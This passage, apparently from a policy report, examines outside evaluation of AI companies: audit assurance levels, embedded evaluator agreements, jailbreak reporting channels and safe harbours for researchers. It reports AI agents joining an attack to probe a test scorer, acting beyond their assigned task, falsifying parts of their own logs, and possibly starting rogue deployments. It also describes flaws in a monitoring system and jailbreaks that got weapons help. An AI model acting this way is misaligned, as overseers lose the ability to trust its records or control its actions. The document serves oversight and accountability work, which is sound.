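Contracts can solve part of the problem. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of everything a tester does. These measures mostly protect the company, and the logs make the evaluator's position worse. Companies could easily help evaluators by giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number. Outsiders could then check that the version on sale is the one they tested, without learning how it works.

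The technical remedies are less mature. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Researchers have used such proofs to protect models during audits, but *Ensuring mutual privacy* found no work that would let a company prove to an evaluator that it was not recording the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that could run the test on the model without letting either side read the other's data. An early demonstration could run only simple benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

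Both sides could instead trust a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what that side needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to agree on whom to trust.

There are reasonable objections to letting evaluators keep more of their methods secret. Nobody can catch mistakes in methods they can't inspect, and companies know their own models best. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. One answer is to give evaluators more information about the model, though they would still sometimes spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. A practical compromise would be for the company to help with practice questions while the evaluator keeps the final questions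 secret until the last run.

### Researchers outside the chosen circle

Government institutes and hired testers mostly look for dangers that governments and companies already take seriously. In a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies control who gets special access and can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, though it later recruited more widely. Biological weapons were already a priority for several companies, so a biosecurity expert had a better chance of being invited than someone studying a less prominent risk.

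Researchers found racist material and images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train AI models. They needed nobody's permission to search it because it was public. Outsiders cannot search a closed company's training data in the same way.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) lists six criteria for effective outside scrutiny, which form the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources, and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for problems beyond a fixed checklist. For access, the paper recommends that researchers have at least the model without some of its safeguards, related models for comparison, the filters and other parts of the finished product, background information, data on the model's effects, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Many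 researchers could do some fine-tuning in 2024, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that they often lacked access to the models with fewer safeguards and to the filters.

Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent body decide who gets this access. Researchers would apply with their plans, and the body would vet them, provide subsidised access to models, and authorise work on more sensitive material through a research interface or a secure environment. In one voluntary version, a review board would recommend projects but the developer would make the final decision. A stronger version would follow the EU's Digital Services Act, under which large online platforms can refuse a researcher's request only if they don't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

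Companies can fairly object that some applicants might misuse an unprotected model. But most of these researchers would not need real information about biological weapons. They could train a model to refuse questions about an invented, harmless topic and study how those refusals fail. Access to dangerous material could remain limited to a few vetted specialists.

The choice of mediator has become harder since 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen suggested that the US National Science Foundation could run the programme with advice from a consortium attached to what is now CAISSI. The centre's recent troubles suggest that a government body can protect researchers from companies but leave them exposed to political pressure. Harrington and Vermeulen also mention spreading the responsibility among several organisations, such as universities. Each would receive an access key, authorise researchers in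 its network and answer for any misuse. A company or government that wanted to exclude a particular researcher would then have to persuade more than one organisation.

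## Can outside evaluators working inside a company supply the missing evidence?

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements. The terms of these agreements differ a good deal, and they determine which gaps in the published record an evaluator can fill.

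### The case for audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot establish trust in the most capable systems. Some important details are confidential for good reasons, and others mean little without expert judgement. A headteacher with the complete logs of 300 attacks on a tutoring assistant would not know whether the attacks were any good. Readers of a published report also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out its worst findings.

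In other industries, auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI. Their auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do well in tests and still cause damage if its sandbox leaks or staff misjudge an alert, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Each finding would come with conditions and would lapse when they no longer held. For example, an auditor's approval of a filter would lapse if the company replaced that filter.

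Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would gain from demand for audits. Their proposals for growing the industry therefore deserve close scrutiny, but their affiliations do not weaken the point about confidential evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so readers can tell a light check from a thorough one.

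At AAL-1, described as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. They might find that a certain model resisted a certain set of attacks, assuming the company gave them the model it named and described it honestly. They could not rule out problems elsewhere in the company, such as a more capable model that staff were already using.

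AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information than AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. An auditor could compare a claim about monitoring with the monitoring records and ask the engineers about any gaps. But a company determined to mislead could still hide the damaging records. Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should start with AAL-1 and the leading ones should soon aim for AAL-2.

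Auditors at AAL-3 would make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Neither of these two levels is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the company had shown it every relevant model and log, and that no spare computers were training something else. Methods for proving this without exposing trade secrets, such as the sealed chip areas described in the previous section, are at an early stage. There is also a shortage of people, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models at all. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials of the higher levels.

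### METR's first pilots

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried several ways of working inside AI companies. The broadest involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The report assesses whether the AI agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March could deliberately cause harm there.

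According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge. METR worded this conclusion cautiously and gave no probability. None of the four could have made this comparison across companies alone, since none can inspect its rivals' unreleased models.

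METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, according to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least learn whether the removed material affects its conclusions.

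Other projects came with tighter controls. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's unedited reasoning traces and a version without guardrails. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its safeguards in live use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

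OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it. Although the evaluators had some of the deepest access of any pilot, the public received some of the thinnest evidence. Both groups said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Six days on the Hugging Face case

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack overlapped with that pilot. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to explain how it had compiled the data, and on 15 and 16 August to provide a fuller set of transcripts, because the investigators had pointed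 out gaps.

The extra visits let the investigators correct a mistake. On the third one, they learned that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had believed it referred to a phase of a project. A two-day investigation would probably have missed the mistake.

The team had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' actions and reasoning. To read every transcript during their six days on site, each of the three team members would have had to finish about 70 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones reported.

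About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Reasoning traces also showed agents joining after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had falsified small parts of its own record. Future investigators will therefore have to check whether logs are genuine, even when a company hands over everything it has.

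OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. The period it chose, 26 June to 13 July, was longer than the week Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own server, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. They could explain what the agents had done, but not why staff had decided in June that the evaluation could continue.

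OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It again stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Investigators will face the same pressure whenever a company can choose whether to let them come back.

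According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation of such an incident should determine which safeguards were active, whether the agents had deceived people, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It should also trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

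### The Forum's conditions and the companies' terms

On 18 September, soon after the pledges by Amodei and Altman, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories of this open letter include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

- evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write
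- each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them air their disagreements
- evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms
- the company cannot punish them for unwelcome results, whether through lawsuits or loss of funding
- they get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for operating conditions, as a model for such terms. METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio adopted it early, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it works under at OpenAI. Readers can then see where the conditions fell short, even if the evaluator could not improve them.

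OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable where publication would help attackers, as long as it has a time limit. There is much less reason to delay a finding about how managers handled a warning, because attackers can't use it.

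On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them or their successors under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

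The table sets the letter's conditions beside these terms and the ones Anthropic gave METR in October.

| | The letter | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not specified | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks | Under way since October 2026 |
| Systems and data | Everything that senior staff use for similar risk assessments | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
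| Contact with staff | Direct, candid, one-to-one | Apollo may talk freely only to approved staff; Transluce gets researchers who can provide context | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect a few critical interests | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public |
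| Publication | Findings and evidence, under the evaluator's editorial control | Apollo two reports; Transluce one, on released models only; Goodfire some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI has the right to request redaction of "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce can tell the public if redactions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

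Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could have warned the committee about that model but not the public or other developers.

Apollo has somewhat stronger publication rights. It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can still withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

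Another rule covers what Apollo hears in conversation. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule harder to abuse.

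### The dispute over OpenAI's programme

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics soon pointed out that the agreements did not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

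Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, after Altman had made his public commitment. The three are not neutral witnesses, having just lost their jobs, but they had seen the earlier collaborations from the inside.

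The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. He also finds that none of the four assignments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had wanted to examine internal incidents more widely, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Mowshowitz still thinks the four projects are worth having. He expects valuable results from three of the assessors but is less sure about Goodfire.

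OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

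The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and calls the pilot a first step. How much this matters depends on what each assessor is trying to find out. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and it needs checkpoints and transcripts far more than office messages to find misbehaviour there. An investigator who wanted to know whether managers had ignored a warning would need those messages and private interviews. OpenAI's first phase is much better suited to finding faults in models than in how the company makes decisions.

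### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six-person team has company laptops and office space. Anthropic has given up any right to block the team's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly contest redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

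These terms apply only to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them.

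UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, adding that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's company sells security services, but the problem is real, and the Hugging Face investigators also had far too much material to read. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

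Other companies have been less specific. The Forum's letter cites September posts by the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the calls for embedded evaluators, but expressing support in a post does not settle how long an evaluator may stay or who controls the report.

### Should evaluators publish evidence or verdicts?

If an embedded team spent four months at a company and then announced that the company's safeguards were adequate, a reader who trusted neither the company nor the team would learn almost nothing. Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she applies this to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, giving her personal view rather than METR's.

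She argues that verification requires a precise claim and an accepted way to test it, and that neither exists for this risk. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. She concludes that evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence however they can, and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the results meant.

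Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies could learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which is difficult in private because of the social and legal obstacles to sharing information with competitors. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They might weigh safety and speed differently, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from rapid development. Third, outsiders could judge the evaluators. A company that hired a friendly team would find it harder to use a favourable verdict to deflect criticism if the team had to explain what it had examined and how.

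She concedes that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, published an appendix on their methods but not their code or the instructions they gave their AI agents. Because those agents did much of the analysis, other researchers cannot fully check the work.

Brookings, an American research institute, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) a day before Cotra's essay. It starts from the companies' promises of access and considers how to make the results useful. Cotra and Brookings agree at least that an evaluator's presence inside a company is of little use to the public until it produces something others can use. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, with its 61 private pages and brief public summary, is a good example of the difference between access and public evidence.

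Cotra's approach and that of Brundage and colleagues, whose auditors would publish conclusions for outsiders to rely on, seem to conflict but suit different questions. An auditor can confirm that a company encrypted its checkpoints without publishing details that might help a thief. Whether a model would resist human control is still a research question, and outsiders who relied on a verdict alone would be trusting it more than the science justifies. Even on such questions, some evidence has to stay private. An evaluator could give that part to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for companies' own test reports.

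### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. If a firm with ten staff gets half its income from one developer, a harsh report could lead to five layoffs. Even without falsifying results, the firm could choose easier tests or describe ambiguous findings more favorably. Developers could also choose whichever evaluator had been most lenient with their competitors.

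METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, estimated that they had spent about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford to replace for every investigation. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and workspace.

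Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. Even so, the Forum's letter would bar evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess, so readers need to know whether Goodfire has any with OpenAI. They also need to know whether Accenture, the large consultancy whose AI business will evaluate Anthropic's models, has any with Anthropic.

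Brundage and colleagues accept that private firms, including for-profit ones, will do some of the auditing. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

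One such way is a pooled fund. Developers would pay into it in proportion to their revenue or the computing power they use, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that criticized one company would then not lose its income, especially if grants ran for several years. The developers could not be allowed to appoint or remove board members, or the board would have the same conflict of interest that the evaluators had. Small developers might object to paying for inspections that mostly concern the largest ones, which is an argument for a revenue threshold like those in the state laws.

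The fund would not end evaluators' dependence on companies for access, which METR described in its footnote. A company could still refuse to invite an evaluator back. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will partly limit that power by requiring large developers to give an auditor the access it needs every year, although the developers will still pay for the audits.

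## How can independent researchers test models and report flaws safely?

Anyone with an account can test a commercial model, and outside researchers have found many of the known ways around safeguards. Unlike METR or Apollo, they have no agreement with the company, whose terms of service usually forbid their tests. If they discover a serious flaw, they may struggle to find anyone at the company who will accept the report.

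### The risks of testing without permission

The most immediate risk for independent researchers is an account ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, whatever the tester's purpose. They knew of good-faith researchers who had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, without warning or explanation after he investigated whether its tool plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and e-mail addresses make it hard to open another account. A ban can also stop unrelated research that depends on the same account.

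Two American laws could support a lawsuit against a researcher who tests a model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. A company whose terms forbid jailbreaks could argue that a tester who used one exceeded their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to jailbreaks, but companies do make such arguments. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss The New York Times' copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but companies can still bring civil suits.

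According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks lead some researchers to choose less risky topics, wait for someone else to go first, or share their findings only with a few friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so it doesn't show how many others gave up.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. Researchers would have to test only the systems the company names, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep them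 confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The protection a safe harbour offers depends largely on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research in 2024 but reserved this decision for themselves, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could not count on being protected. Under the proposal, researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court. A criminal posing as a researcher would gain nothing, because he could not show that he had followed the rules.

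The technical half deals with bans. A researcher and a criminal may send the same requests, and a company's monitoring can't easily tell them apart. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, a solution Harrington and Vermeulen also mention, but the company could still undermine this by accepting only a few friendly partners. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent review, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. An appeal is easier to set up, but it helps researchers only after their work has stopped.

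Neither half would protect anyone from criminal law. In many places it is a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, even if a model generated it during a test, and only governments can make exceptions.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading a draft, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, made a new call for protections. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, now has separate entries for a general safe harbour and one for AI research. Its record of an older Anthropic programme, now closed, lists the general safe harbour as granted and leaves the AI entry blank. The whistleblower protections in California's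 and Illinois's laws cover employees, so they don't help outside researchers.

### How software companies handle flaws

Over decades, the software industry has developed a process called coordinated disclosure for handling flaws reported by outsiders. A researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to keep it secret for a set period, called an embargo, so that the company can repair it before attackers learn of it. The details become public when the embargo ends, which prevents the company from suppressing the report.

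If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It receives the report, contacts the affected vendors, helps arrange the embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which gives everyone a common way to refer to them.

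Models fit this procedure less well than ordinary software, partly because their behaviour varies from run to run. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a new reporting tool, that a model has no clear dividing line between a state in which an attack works and one in which it doesn't. Suppose a message gets the school's tutoring assistant to write a finished essay once in 20 tries. A company employee who sends it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, and may dismiss the report. Ten refusals after a repair would be equally weak evidence that the flaw was gone. The company may also have changed the model in the meantime without showing users a new version number.

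A jailbreak can work on several companies' models even if those companies share no code. A coordinator therefore can't use a list of shared components to work out whom to warn, as it often can with software flaws. Somebody has to try the jailbreak on each model, which may break each company's terms of service.

Repairs are also less certain. A developer can add a filter or train a model to refuse a request, but the model may keep the underlying ability, and a new wording may get past both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to exploit a fundamental ability and take a long time to fix. Those could still work when a 90-day embargo ends. Whether researchers should publish them then is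 part of a wider dispute about attack research.

### Where to report a jailbreak in 2026

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, with three programmes between them. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers.

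| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants and invited experts | Anyone |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | The agreement covers all findings | Allowed, once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

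A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The two biology programmes are bug bounties, and their published terms are as restrictive as Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but little else. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale set by an internal rubric, and it alone decides which jailbreaks count. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

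Both programmes also ask participants to get answers to a set of biological questions, which is a narrower scope than the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. A jailbreak that worked only for chemistry would apparently not qualify. However, OpenAI has since doubled its $25,000 reward and takes applications on a rolling basis, which partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about programmes that open for only a month or two. OpenAI also launched a bounty open to the public for prompts that extract users' private data from ChatGPT, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

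Secrecy is useful here because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous until the company repairs it. It is harder to justify a ban on disclosure that continues after the repair and has no exception for governments or other affected developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers the company's computer systems, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them. A participant in its biology programme who reported a jailbreak to other affected developers could be breaking the agreement.

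Participants also have no independent check on how the company rates their findings. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attacks has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave writes that the companies listen to FAR.AI, which has personal contacts there, but still dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for repairs.

Researchers who can't or won't join a bounty have few options. In 2024, Anthropic gave an e-mail address for other reports about model safety, and 0DIN, a platform run by Mozilla, takes reports about any company's models. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs people to an e-mail address. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated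 reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and Google DeepMind also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. However, Longpre and colleagues found in their work on FLARE-AI that Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines. It sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, which let users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works or guarantees a response. Google may be right that repairs take a long time, but that is not a reason to refuse detailed reports, because its engineers would need them to make those repairs.

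Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew about a flaw could help prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but an overworked safety team could equally explain SpaceXAI's silence.

### The more open channel for Fable 5

Anthropic set up its cyber programme under unusual pressure. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of an alleged jailbreak that let users get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and partners including Amazon, and concluded that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

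The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a common scale and the new programme when it restored the model. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but they are free to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Its publication rule is similar to the one in Anthropic's general bug bounty, which supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing.

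There seems to be little reason to keep a biological jailbreak secret permanently when a cyber one can eventually be disclosed. Biological details may need a longer embargo, but a researcher could report that she had found a universal jailbreak, and how long it took to fix, without publishing those details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure on Anthropic more than the severity of the risks.

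### One report through FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven questions on one from OpenAI to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Eight systems had a process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors. The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its Fable 5 channel.

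They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that produces one report for many recipients. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both the model behind the tutoring assistant and a rival's model. She first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last, the tool would stop the report and direct her to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. She answers no, yes and no, so the tool treats her finding as a vulnerability.

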